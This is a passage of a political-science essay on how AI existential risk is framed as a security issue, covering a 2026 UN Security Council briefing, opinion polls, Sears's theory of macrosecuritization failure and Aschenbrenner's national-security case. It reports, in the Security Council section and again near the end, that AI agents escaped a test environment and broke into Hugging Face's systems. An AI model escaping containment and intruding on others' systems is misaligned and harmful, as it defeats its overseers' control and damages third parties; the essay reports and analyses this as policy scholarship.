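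Von der Leyen was part of the warning's audience before she became one of its speakers, and her office gave the sentence a standing in Brussels that a non-profit organization in San Francisco could not have given it. The example shows that the warning resonated with a powerful politician, but not that she or the Parliament accepted exceptional measures, since drafting a code of practice in working groups is ordinary politics.

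Later events have undercut another example from the same article. Bareis and colleagues write that Vice President JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. By September 2026, the administration he serves in was leading the opposition to new international controls on AI.

### The Security Council briefing

That opposition was visible on September 23, 2026, when France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI and international security. Bengio briefed the Council with three company heads: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The speakers could point to an incident OpenAI had acknowledged in July, in which its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke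 into Hugging Face's systems.

Earlier that month, Amodei had published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. At the Council he described the danger in stronger terms, saying that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him as calling AI governance "the most important global security issue facing the world today". According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*, he also told the members that the risks were grave enough to concern the Council and not only ministries of economy or information technology.

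Amodei's appeal is close to a textbook securitizing move, since he named humanity as the referent object and asked governments to move the issue from economic ministries to the body responsible for war and peace. Yet the measures he proposed were far milder than his description of the threat. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and a way for states to evaluate the most capable models and verify each other's commitments. He also wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control.

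Altman warned that people could "lose control of the future to AI", and asked for shared standards and a fast system for reporting incidents. He also said that the most important decisions had to go through democratic processes and could not be left to laboratories in San Francisco, which a politician seeking emergency powers would be unlikely to say.

Bengio came closest to emergency language. "The dangers are real and imminent," he said, as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He told the members they faced an unprecedented threat that none could contain alone. But he, too, asked for things that normal politics can provide, including licences, a common definition of an AI incident and international agreements on safer designs.

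Delangue complained, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, that coverage can frighten the public needlessly when it describes AI in human terms and uses images from science fiction. Although his own company, Hugging Face, had been attacked in July, he saw a greater danger in unequal access to AI, both between attackers and defenders and between powerful countries and the rest. He told the Council that Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

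Council members disagreed about what should follow. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said of the company heads, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He promised to make the control of AI central to the G20's discussions when Britain chairs the group in 2027, and to seek a single set of global safety standards. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders.

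Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with new global structures. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and on September 29 he vowed never to "stifle" it. In the passages that Borenstein and Peltz and The Indian Express quote, Kratsios objected to the remedy but did not call the danger imaginary. Under the two-part test, objecting to the remedy is enough to withhold acceptance.

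RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports that the meeting produced neither an international agreement nor a common limit on the pace of development. The United States can veto any substantive Council resolution, so its refusal matters more than most countries'. Balzacq's remark that states can do without the Council concerned a government that wants to go to war, which it can do alone if its own institutions agree. The remark doesn't apply here because no government can limit AI development worldwide by itself. Even with the full support of its legislature and public, it would need the consent of the other countries that build these systems.

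### When the maker gives the warning

Manufacturers rarely warn the Security Council that their products could endanger humanity. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades denying that cigarettes caused cancer. Amodei and Altman have unusual authority because they know what their companies are building, but their listeners also have more reason than usual to wonder about their motives.

Many critics think that those who give such warnings gain influence. Bareis and colleagues argue that powerful companies promote the idea of human-level AI to increase their value. A company that develops AI and also warns that it may escape control, they write, is certain to attract attention from politicians, journalists and the public. That attention can get its executives into meetings where officials write the rules. Strict rules may help an established company against its competitors, because a licence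 that costs a large laboratory a tiny part of its revenue could ruin a start-up.

There is good evidence that AI companies have access to policymakers. Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council, and large AI companies signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. The accord calls for internal and external reviews but is voluntary, as Pointer (2026) notes in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*. Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023 and OpenAI opposed the California safety bill the following year, which suggests that a company can support the warning and still oppose a particular law.

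The evidence about motives is thinner. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, found through a database search in September 2024. Hardly any considered the chips, investment and political conditions on which advanced AI depends, and only one explicitly addressed the strategic interests and power of large technology companies. This is a serious gap in the literature, but a review of academic papers cannot show why companies issue warnings. Researchers would need lobbying records, internal documents or interviews to find out.

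Defenders of the companies can reply that a warning invites restriction, and the Council meeting offers some support for this. Miliband argued that the company heads were themselves admitting that preventing disaster could not be left to them. According to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bengio likewise told the Council that AI companies admit the risks are catastrophic, and he called for licensing. He also urged governments to reject the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, because the race results from their own choices. Politicians and judges can quote such a public admission for years.

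Some of the proposals would also burden the companies. Amodei asked for checks that would let foreign governments assess his company's models, and promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary. According to Zee News' *'Too powerful, too intimidating'*, Altman told the Council that competition does not justify rash decisions and that companies had slowed down on their own before and would do so again. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model over safety concerns, which must have been expensive. But the summer's incidents had given the company a direct reason to cancel, so the decision is weak evidence about whether warnings lead to restrictions.

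Both accounts can be true of the same company, since a licensing system may both restrict a large laboratory and protect it from newcomers. Altman's and Amodei's speeches cannot settle the matter, but comparing the companies' positions on specific bills would reveal more. Support for a law that binds the largest laboratories first would be evidence against the cynical view, while support only for rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow would be evidence for it.

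### What the public has accepted

Surveys from the autumn of 2026 show that Americans are worried about AI, but the surveys measure several different things. Between September 24 and 28, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked US adults about the speed of AI development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% called it too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Pointer reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast". These answers express an opinion about pace, which people can hold because they fear for their jobs, the environment or the human race.

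In the same poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. This is closer to a demand for action, but it does not specify how the government should act. Someone who wants ordinary safety inspections could give the same answer as someone who wants soldiers to guard every data centre. About as many respondents wanted the government to protect workers, so the result does not show that they put survival before everything else, as securitization would require.

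Other pollsters asked more directly about the danger. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk of this kind. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) describes a Politico poll with a similar majority. The articles appeared two days apart and may concern the same survey, so they should not count as independent confirmation. Both results measure belief, which is the first half of what the theory calls acceptance.

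Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to a CBS News poll reported in *Will AI harm humans?*, but they want to slow AI development, not stop it. People who thought their survival depended on ending AI development would presumably want to end it. A legislature could also slow development through normal politics, by requiring testing.

None of these results shows whether people would consent to exceptional measures. To find out, a survey would have to ask about a specific breach of the usual rules, such as allowing the government to seize computers without a court order or to restrict AI research in secret. A framing experiment could also test whether the wording of a warning affects what people accept. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about AI as a threat of extinction or as a product that needs safety rules, then ask both groups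 which measures they would accept. If the extinction text increased fear but not support for seizing computers, the securitizing move would have failed.

The polls also cannot show who persuaded the public. Landymore writes as though Americans got their fears from the leaders of AI companies, but respondents had also heard about AI agents breaking into websites, and some had older images in mind. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he mainly worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also mentioned the 1984 film *The Terminator*.

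### Legislators and governments

Legislators are a legal audience, so their votes matter more than their private beliefs. Members of both parties in Congress have proposed ways to regulate AI, but Pointer reports that none is likely to advance soon because Congress is in recess before the midterm elections. The delay does not mean that Congress has rejected the proposals. Even a vote in favour would not show whether legislators believed AI posed a danger of extinction, because they could support the same bill to protect jobs or prevent cyberattacks.

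Presidents and ministers are an audience for the warnings, but they can also act on them, sometimes under powers they already hold. Their public statements are some evidence of what they believe and what they consent to. Miliband expressed belief when he said the company heads were right, but the common standards he proposed are normal politics. Trump refused even those. Two-thirds of US adults disapprove of his handling of AI, but the Democrats have gained little from this, with 23% of adults trusting them to do a better job on AI, 21% trusting the Republicans and 39% trusting neither.

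In the autumn of 2026, most American adults want slower AI development, but the president, whose agreement any international limit would need, refuses to give it. This is nearly the reverse of Tony Blair's situation before the Iraq war.

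## Why states have seldom acted on threats to all of humanity

An international limit on AI would require rival governments to put humanity's survival ahead of any advantage over one another. Since 1945, governments have faced similar choices over nuclear weapons, germ warfare, the ozone layer and the climate, and more often than not they have failed to act together.

### Securitization above the state

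The Copenhagen School first developed its theory for states, nations and other large but limited groups. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, call this the middle level of world politics, between the individual and the international system. They had expected most securitization to happen there, partly because groups of this size can easily present each other as threats. Speakers who appeal on behalf of one person or all of humanity have trouble finding an audience.

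The school's 1998 book had already suggested that middle-sized groups hold loyalty so well because they have rivals, and rivalry strengthens each group's sense of itself. Before 1914, French politicians who warned about Germany and German politicians who warned about France gave each other evidence, and gave their listeners a reason to feel French or German. Humanity has no such rival. It also lacks the institutions of a state. Most countries have laws that give officials special powers when a national emergency is declared, but declaring a global emergency generally gives nobody special powers.

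Some security claims have nevertheless succeeded on a larger scale. Buzan and Wæver's examples of macrosecuritization were the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror. A successful claim of this kind subsumes many smaller conflicts. The Cold War affected even the hunters of northern Greenland. According to Jacobsen, Wæver and Gad's *Greenland in Arctic Security*, the American air base at Thule left Denmark without full sovereignty over the island, and a forced relocation threatened the identity of the Inughuit people and the livelihoods of their households.

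The Cold War and the war on terror divided the world into camps, so politicians could still point to an enemy, as they do at the middle level. Campaigners against nuclear weapons and climate change have no such enemy, because they speak for everyone against a physical danger that people have created. Governments have done much less of what these campaigners ask.

### Sears's theory

In his doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto, the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears tried to explain why states have seldom acted on threats to all of humanity. He defended it in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), though other writers often date it to 2023. He died in a fire in Montreal in March 2023, before he could turn the dissertation into a book.

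The great powers have agreed to act on some threats to all of humanity but not on others, and Sears wanted to know why. Most theories of international politics assume that states want to survive, and no state would survive the end of humanity, so one would expect governments to give such threats top priority.

He called the bad outcome macrosecuritization failure. It occurs when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents an issue as an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action to survive it, but states do not respond in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger".

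No world government can speak or act for humanity, so the decision falls to the great powers. In a 2021 paper, Sears identified these powers by an unusual test, whether a state has the material capacity to destroy humanity. Belfield (2023), a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, recalls in the tribute *Nathan Sears* that he named the United States, Russia and China. These governments control much of what threatens humanity, and each is also an audience that the others have to persuade.

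Inside each government, two narratives compete.

| | Humanity securitization | National securitization |
|---|---|---|
| Referent object | Humankind | The nation |
| Threat | The weapon, technology or damage itself | A rival, who may gain the upper hand |
| Measures | Mutual restraint, shared control, limits on sovereignty | Military strength, deterrence, staying ahead |

Believing that a new weapon endangers humanity and fearing that a rival will get it first usually lead to opposite policies. The first gives a government reason to want nobody to have the weapon, while the second gives it reason to get the weapon quickly. Officials can sincerely hold both views, which is why the outcome is often uncertain for a time.

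Sears thought that three conditions decide which narrative wins. The first is how stable the distribution of power among states is. When an old order has collapsed or one country is rising fast, leaders fear falling behind because a small lead may become a lasting advantage. The second is the power and interests of domestic securitizing actors, such as scientists, generals and industries, which compete to influence the government. The third is what leaders themselves believe threatens them. Macrosecuritization fails when these conditions make the great powers fear each other more than the common danger.

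### Control of atomic energy, 1942–1946

The American bomb programme began with fear of a rival. Scientists who had fled Europe believed that Germany might build an atomic bomb first, and in 1942 the US Army took charge of the work. By the end of 1944, American investigators had good evidence that Germany was far from building a bomb, but the programme continued at full speed.

Scientists with inside knowledge offered the competing narrative. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met President Roosevelt in August 1944 and urged him to approach the Soviet Union about international control before the atomic bomb was ready. A month later Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep the bomb secret and to have Bohr's activities investigated. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the scientists could speak in public, and for some months senior officials listened to them. The leaders of the United States,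 Britain and Canada proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy in November 1945, and the General Assembly created it the following January in its first resolution.

An American committee then proposed that an international authority run the world's uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants, so that any country caught building its own would clearly be breaking the rules. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch added punishments for violators that no state could veto. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," he told the commission in June 1946. His speech is one of the clearest examples of a securitizing move on behalf of humanity.

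Under Baruch's plan, however, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, then settle the details of control. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors while it had no bomb of its own. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have had to give up its bombs and hope that the Soviet Union was not making one.

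The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, while the talks were still going on. At the end of December the commission adopted the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

All of Sears's conditions favoured the national narrative here. The war had destroyed the old balance of power, and nobody knew what would replace it. The scientists lost influence to officials and officers who valued the American monopoly. As for beliefs, Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb within weeks of Hiroshima.

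### Biological weapons, 1968–1972

By the late 1960s the balance between the United States and the Soviet Union was much steadier, since each could destroy the other with nuclear weapons and both knew it. In 1968 Britain proposed negotiating on biological weapons separately from chemical weapons, which armies were less willing to give up.

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, saying that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". Biologists, including Matthew Meselson of Harvard, had lobbied his administration, and his advisers doubted that the weapons had much military use. In March 1971, the Soviet Union dropped its demand that a single treaty ban both chemical and biological weapons. The two countries submitted identical draft treaties that August, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

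Sears treats the Biological Weapons Convention as a case of great-power consensus. It banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the suspect might hold a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built what Belfield calls the largest biological weapons programme ever, and the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. Belfield says he would have pressed Sears on whether the convention should count as a success.

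The Biological Weapons Convention probably should not count as a success by Sears's own definition, which requires that the response of states reduce the danger. In the Soviet Union the danger grew. A defender of his verdict could reply that the convention made germ weapons illegitimate, so that even a superpower had to hide them. That is an achievement, though a smaller one than making humankind secure.

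National interest may also explain the agreement. Biological weapons were cheap compared with nuclear ones, so they might have helped weaker states threaten stronger ones, which gave countries with nuclear arsenals a reason to ban them. Nixon's government also had little interest in keeping its biological weapons, although he spoke of mankind when he gave them up.

### Artificial intelligence from 2014

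Sears's third case begins in 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how an AI far more capable than people could escape their control, and Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Open letters from researchers followed, but governments were more interested in competing for the lead in AI. In 2017 China's government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The US Congress set up its National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence a year later. In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale of advanced chips to China. Sears concluded that the great powers had treated AI mainly as a route to national supremacy, and he classed the case as a failure.

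His account stops just before most of the relevant events. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, a month after he defended the dissertation. The one-sentence statement on extinction risk, the dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, and the company heads' appearance before the Security Council all came later.

The early date also weakens the case as evidence that rivalry kept states from acting. Until 2022 the gravest warnings concerned systems that nobody had built, and experts disagreed about whether anybody could. Governments might well have ignored such warnings even without rivals. To show that rivalry was responsible, one would need evidence from a period in which leaders took the danger seriously and still chose to compete.

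The Security Council meeting of September 2026 is closer to such a test, and the American refusal of new controls partly supports Sears. But Trump presented international authority, not a rival state, as the threat. Sears's scheme does not clearly describe a national narrative like this, in which the Other is a form of world government.

### Ten cases and their outcomes

Sears also went through seven other cases more briefly. The table lists all ten, with his view of whether the great powers reached agreement.

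| Issue | Great-power agreement? | What states did |
|---|---|---|
| Control of atomic energy | No | The UN commission reached deadlock |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Yes | They made the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968; nine states now have the weapons |
| Biological weapons | Yes | They made the 1972 convention, which the Soviet Union broke |
| Ozone hole | Yes | They agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals responsible |
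| Nuclear winter | Yes | The superpowers began to reduce their arsenals in the late 1980s |
| Global warming | No | They signed a convention in 1992 that set no binding cuts |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | No | 122 states adopted a treaty in 2017; no nuclear-armed state joined |
| Artificial intelligence | No | They competed for leadership |
| Climate emergency | No | Parliaments declared emergencies that created few new powers |
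| Biodiversity loss | No | They fully met none of the 20 global targets for 2020 |

In 1983, scientists published the nuclear winter hypothesis, which holds that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. It gave both superpowers a reason to think that even a one-sided nuclear attack would be suicidal. It is hard to say how much the hypothesis contributed to the arms reductions, because Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted to save money and end the Cold War.

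The response to the ozone hole is the clearest success. British scientists reported in 1985 that the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, was thinning badly over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, every member of the United Nations eventually joined it, and the layer is slowly recovering.

The Montreal Protocol was an ordinary treaty. Diplomats negotiated it, governments ratified it without suspending laws or bypassing parliaments, and manufacturers had years to switch to substitutes. If the best example of successful macrosecuritization required no exceptional measures, then "extraordinary action" in Sears's definition means little more than serious action, and normal politics saved the ozone layer.

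Great powers can also respond to a common danger without using either of Sears's narratives. China's leaders have called for the abolition of nuclear weapons for decades, but not on the grounds that the weapons could destroy humanity. They also tend to discuss climate change as a matter of international politics rather than security. A scheme with two kinds of securitization does not account for a government that keeps an issue on the agenda without securitizing it.

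### Can ten cases support the theory?

The ten cases amount to fewer independent ones, because four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, and these share many of the same governments, experts and disputes. Scholars also disagree about the outcomes. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, hold that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far, although Sears counts non-proliferation and nuclear winter as agreements. Belfield would add the superpowers' 1972 agreement to control missile defences as an excellent example of consensus. The United States withdrew from that treaty thirty years later, so whether it counts depends on how long an agreement has to last.

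Sears studied only three cases in full and explained them with three conditions. If each condition can favour the national narrative or not, there are eight possible combinations. In 1946 all three favoured it, and around 1970 all three leaned the other way. When conditions change together, a historian cannot tell which mattered. A more informative case would have a stable balance of power and a leader convinced of the danger, but a hostile military establishment.

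Sears also knew the outcome of each case before he analysed it. Governments constantly produce both national and humanitarian language, so someone who knows that a negotiation failed can easily find nationalist documents. In June 1946, Baruch was warning of a choice between "the quick and the dead" while the navy prepared its nuclear tests at Bikini. An observer at the time might have struggled to say which narrative was winning. A fairer test would have readers classify documents written before a decision without knowing what was decided.

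How much states would have to sacrifice explains the pattern about as well as the competition between narratives does. States agreed to give up germ weapons, which they valued little, and ozone-destroying chemicals, which industry could replace. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, and none of them gave up its whole arsenal because of nuclear winter. In the cases where states failed to act, they would have had to give up the bomb, rebuild their energy systems or leave valuable land alone. On this reading, leaders choose a narrative that fits what they are already willing to give up. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need cases in which rivalry blocked a remedy that demanded little, or a shared fear produced one that demanded a lot. On either explanation, states would find it hard to act on AI, because the great powers are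 rivals and all expect to gain a great deal from it.

Sears's definition of failure is also a problem, because it depends on whether states do enough to reduce the danger. In the 1998 model, securitization depends on whether an audience accepts a claim. Suppose the great powers sincerely agreed that an engineered virus threatened humanity and closed every laboratory they knew could make it, but missed one. If the danger remained as great as before, the case would count as a macrosecuritization failure, even though the audience had completely accepted the claim.

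A definition of this kind can make an argument look stronger than it is. One writer who used Sears's work to criticize nationalist thinking about AI claimed that national securitization is dangerous by definition if it leads to macrosecuritization failure. A reader objected that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. The writer conceded that he had worded the point badly and that the definition was slippery, since effective action might still follow when macrosecuritization fails. A country could develop strict safety rules purely to protect itself, and its rivals could copy them.

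The objection does not refute Sears's claim that national narratives make common action less likely. That claim is about causes, and history can support or undermine it. But a test of it should record separately whether the great powers accepted the threat, whether they took exceptional measures, and whether the danger fell. The Biological Weapons Convention would rate well on acceptance of the threat but badly on reducing the danger. The Montreal Protocol would rate well on both, although it needed no exceptional measures.

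### Dangers without a deadline

Uchaev and Kvartalnov offer a different explanation. They argue that in modern politics, sovereign states plan as though they and the world will go on indefinitely. A warning that humanity's time may be running out contradicts this assumption, and tends to become an attack on the system of states itself. Policymakers therefore "eternalize" the danger, that is, they come to regard nuclear weapons or a warming climate as something humanity can live with for ever. Uchaev and Kvartalnov trace this habit in the atomic energy talks of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987–1992.

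Their account suits the Baruch episode, in which real control would have required states to give up part of their sovereignty. It explains less well why states act on some threats and not others. The same system of states accepted strict limits on ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, when the climate talks were just beginning. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, adds a psychological reason why nuclear powers are unwilling to disarm, which is that states need a stable sense of who they are. He builds on Sears's earlier proposal that security policy should protect humanity as a whole.

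*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, develops Sears's argument by examining how a technology that could destroy civilization comes into use and stays in use, with the atomic bomb as a cautionary tale. In 1945 people disagreed about whether the bomb was an existential threat. Many scientists and some politicians called for international control or even a world government, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, armies, alliances and industries had grown up around the weapon, and removing it had become very hard. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects.

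States also keep nuclear weapons because deterrence appears to work. Many people believe that it makes major wars rarer but would lead to far worse destruction if it ever failed. The chance of failure in any one year may be low, so each government can reasonably expect to leave office before it happens.

The same weapon can pose a small risk over one presidential term and a large one over centuries. If a catastrophe has the same probability *p* every year, regardless of what happened in other years, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% a year, this chance is about 4% over a four-year term, 26% over thirty years, 63% over a century and 95% over three centuries.

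A hypothetical example shows why leaders might prefer such a bargain. Suppose that without nuclear weapons there is a 2% chance each year of a great war that would kill 50 million people, and that with them the chance falls to 1% but the war would kill 2 billion. Over eight years in office, a leader would see the chance of war fall from about 15% to about 8%. But expected deaths would rise from one million to 20 million a year. Most leaders would benefit from the lower risk of war, and one of their successors would face the disaster.

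The 1% figure is an illustration, since nobody has measured the risk. The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence about the true rate. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons since 1949. At 1% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for those 77 years would be 46%. At a tenth of that risk, it would be 93%, so the record favors the lower figure by only a factor of two. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant. If it started at 1% and fell by a twentieth of its value each year, the total probability of nuclear war would never exceed about 18%. Arms control can therefore matter a great deal even if it never abolishes the weapons.

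Ordinary citizens do not seem to make these calculations. Surveys during and after the Cold War found that many Americans and Russians thought there was a sizable chance that nuclear war would kill them, yet few named it among their country's biggest problems. They saw it as a problem for the distant future, and one they could do nothing about. In securitization theory's terms, they believed in the threat but did not demand exceptional measures.

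The same logic could apply to climate engineering. If governments sprayed sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, they might feel free to keep burning fossil fuels. If a war or pandemic then stopped the spraying, decades of suppressed warming would be released at once. This would be unlikely in any given year, so each government would be tempted to leave the problem to the next.

According to the article, the pattern probably applies to climate engineering but only possibly to AI. Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which last as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, from transition risks, which people face once as the world moves from one condition to another. Nuclear war is a state risk. Many researchers see highly capable AI as a transition risk, because if its makers succeed in giving it safe aims, the worst danger will be over. Later generations would then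 have no low yearly risk to tolerate.

AI may not be so simple, for two reasons. First, the philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung argue that making AI safe may be a long and untidy effort, more like curing all disease than curing polio. Second, a solution that works for one generation of systems may fail for the next. A single gamble with a 10% chance of catastrophe is about as dangerous as ten years at 1% a year, but it is over sooner. If each of seven successive generations of AI brought a new 10% risk, the total chance of catastrophe would be more than half.

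## National security as the rival framing of AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner built *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published on June 4, 2024, around the idea that if humanity has to get through the arrival of highly capable AI only once, it may matter a great deal who gets there first. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on keeping very capable systems under control, and the essay made him the best-known advocate of treating AI as a matter of national security.

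When the thing that must survive is a nation or an alliance, the threat becomes a rival who might build the technology first, and the remedy becomes building it faster. Sears would call this national securitization, although Aschenbrenner speaks for a group of democracies as well as for the United States.

### The case for a long lead

Aschenbrenner opens the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than ten years, because billions of automated researchers would work on it day and night. A lead of one to three years could then matter as much as a lead of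 decades did in 1991. He thinks such a lead might even allow a country to find and destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons.

Leopold Aschenbrenner considers China a serious competitor. He argues that it could build the largest data centres faster, since it added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the whole United States has, and that it could steal the methods it lacked. He fears what its government would do with superintelligence, both at home and abroad. Past dictators had to worry about coups and revolts, but a dictator with an obedient robot army and police force might rule for ever.

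Aschenbrenner also takes the danger from AI itself seriously, and he argues that a lead would help here too, by giving a careful government time to work on safety. Suppose researchers need six extra months to make sure they can control a new system. A country two years ahead can take the six months and still be eighteen months ahead. A country two months ahead would end up four months behind, so it would probably skip the work.

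He calls an international safety treaty "fanciful" because countries would gain too much by cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so a cheat who secretly built a few more would have gained little. In a world without nuclear weapons, the same few warheads would give a cheat enormous power. He expects AI to resemble the second case, since a few months of secret work might bring a decisive advantage. He would wait to offer China a deal until the United States was clearly going to win. China would accept limits on its AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs.

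A developer can lose its lead in AI if a rival steals its model's weights, the numbers the model acquires in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. In *The Project*, the chapter on government control, Aschenbrenner argues that no private company could keep its weights from a determined foreign state. The government, he says, could vet and monitor researchers, restrict their freedom to leave, and guard the data centres. He also prefers an elected government, with its courts and constitution, to the head of a company as the commander of what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in history.

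He predicts a government project by 2027 or 2028, probably a joint venture of merged companies under defence contracts. Some of this would be normal politics. Congress would approve the funding. He also suggests that the Senate confirm key officials, because even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The restrictions on researchers would be closer to exceptional measures.

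The argument about model weights is the strongest part of his case, and it does not depend on his view of China. Even a careful laboratory cannot control how others use its model once someone steals the weights.

The later deal is much less convincing. China would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that, by Aschenbrenner's own account, might be able to destroy China's nuclear forces. The Soviet Union refused to rely on a comparable American promise in 1946.

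The long lead may not exist either. In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a speaker who used to work at the Pentagon says that China has erased the American lead, because models from the Chinese company DeepSeek match American ones from a few months earlier at a tenth of the cost. If he is right, the United States is already in the neck-and-neck race that Aschenbrenner considers most dangerous. Aschenbrenner could reply that this is a reason to tighten security and win the lead back, but trying to win it back would speed up the race, and China could speed up in response.

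### What the essay makes of China

Within weeks of publication, a critic who had studied Sears's dissertation applied it to the essay. He counted 31 uses of "national security" and 6 of "humanity", and found that the six rarely presented humanity as the thing to protect. Humanity comes second in the closing promise to serve "the free world—and all of humanity".

The count exaggerates the contrast because Aschenbrenner often writes "mankind" instead. The word appears at least five times in the chapters on China and the government project and in the conclusion, *Parting Thoughts*. In the conclusion, he warns that people could use the new weapons for "our mutual annihilation" or lose control of the AI systems.

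The critic's evidence about the threat is better. Of the essay's seven uses of "existential", he found one that clearly referred to a danger from AI to humanity and three that described a race with China. Aschenbrenner worries most that China or another adversary will steal a model just before AI begins to improve itself rapidly. A writer speaking for humanity would more likely have worried most about the rapid improvement itself, whoever owned the model.

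Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim, that the government will take charge whether anyone likes it or not, is "not normative, but descriptive." The critic replied that the essay helps to bring about the race it describes, because officials can read the forecast and act on it. If American officials come to believe that a Chinese project is inevitable, they will start their own, which will give China a reason to start the one they feared. Aschenbrenner compares his circle to physicists such as Leo Szilard, who helped to persuade Roosevelt to look into an atomic bomb. Their example shows that a few experts can start such a process.

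Some evidence suggests that the essay had this kind of influence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and protect a state programme, credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea into the mainstream. But it notes that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years, so he may have popularized a plan that would have reached Washington anyway.

The essay's forecast has had mixed results so far. Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own, to bring in the security services. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 came close to this, but that autumn the companies still ran their own laboratories and the White House had settled for a voluntary accord. His deadline has not passed. The case for an emergency project depends heavily on how soon human-level AI arrives, and in an early review on the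 legal website Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) objected that the essay's timeline rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

The critic's most serious objection is that a government with a long lead will struggle to slow down and use that lead for safety. To build the lead, it has to convince Congress, the armed forces and the public that the nation's survival depends on winning. It then has to convince the same people that the country can safely stop for six months, which it will find hard to be sure of itself if it believes a few months could decide everything. The Manhattan Project continued after the fear of a German bomb had passed, and in the late 1950s American politicians campaigned about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union when the United States was ahead.

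Rivals have sometimes restrained themselves, as the superpowers did over biological weapons and missile defences. But each superpower could still destroy the other. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, a country would have to restrain itself when it was about to gain a weapon he calls decisive.

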